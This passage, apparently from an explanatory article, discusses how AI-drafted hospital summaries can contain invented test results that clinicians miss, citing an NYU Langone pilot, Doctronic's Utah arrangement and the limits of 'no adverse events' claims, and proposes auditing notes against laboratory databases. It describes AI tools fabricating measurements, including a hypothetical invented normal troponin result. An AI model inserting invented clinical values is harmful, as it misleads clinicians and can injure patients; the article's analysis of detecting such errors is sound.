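The absence of fabricated results is harder to interpret. Staff have seen invented measurements in drafts, but the outpatient survey did not count how many remained in the final record. Reviewers can miss such errors. In a pilot at NYU Langone, a New York health system, residents edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones. Senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. *MedAgentBrief*, a live evaluation of a similar tool, used physicians' reports of potential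 harm as its main measure. Those reports would not include invented values that physicians did not notice.

Patients are also unlikely to notice. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) points out that patients and their families often detect harm early but usually can't see the AI tools a hospital uses. Suppose a summary reports an invented normal troponin result for the 58-year-old man with chest pain, and a doctor sends him home. If he later has a heart attack, the hospital may record a missed diagnosis. To discover the fabrication, an investigator would have to check the laboratory's database and find that nobody had measured his troponin.

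Such an investigation could be harder in Utah. According to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers whom Nonalgorithmic cites, Doctronic's agreement with the state exempts it from the requirement that other providers keep medical records for their patients and supply copies.

If a widely used tool frequently caused sudden and obvious harm, someone would probably have reported it by now. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against rare, delayed or ambiguous harm, especially in a small pilot. Nonalgorithmic reports Doctronic's claim that there have been no adverse events. Even if a follow-up of 600 patients had found no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 200, at the usual 95% confidence level.

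A hospital could look for fabricated results without waiting for an incident report. It could take a random sample of signed notes that began as AI drafts and check the value, patient and date of every test result against the laboratory's database. This would show how many invented values in the sample had passed a clinician's review, whether or not they had harmed anyone.
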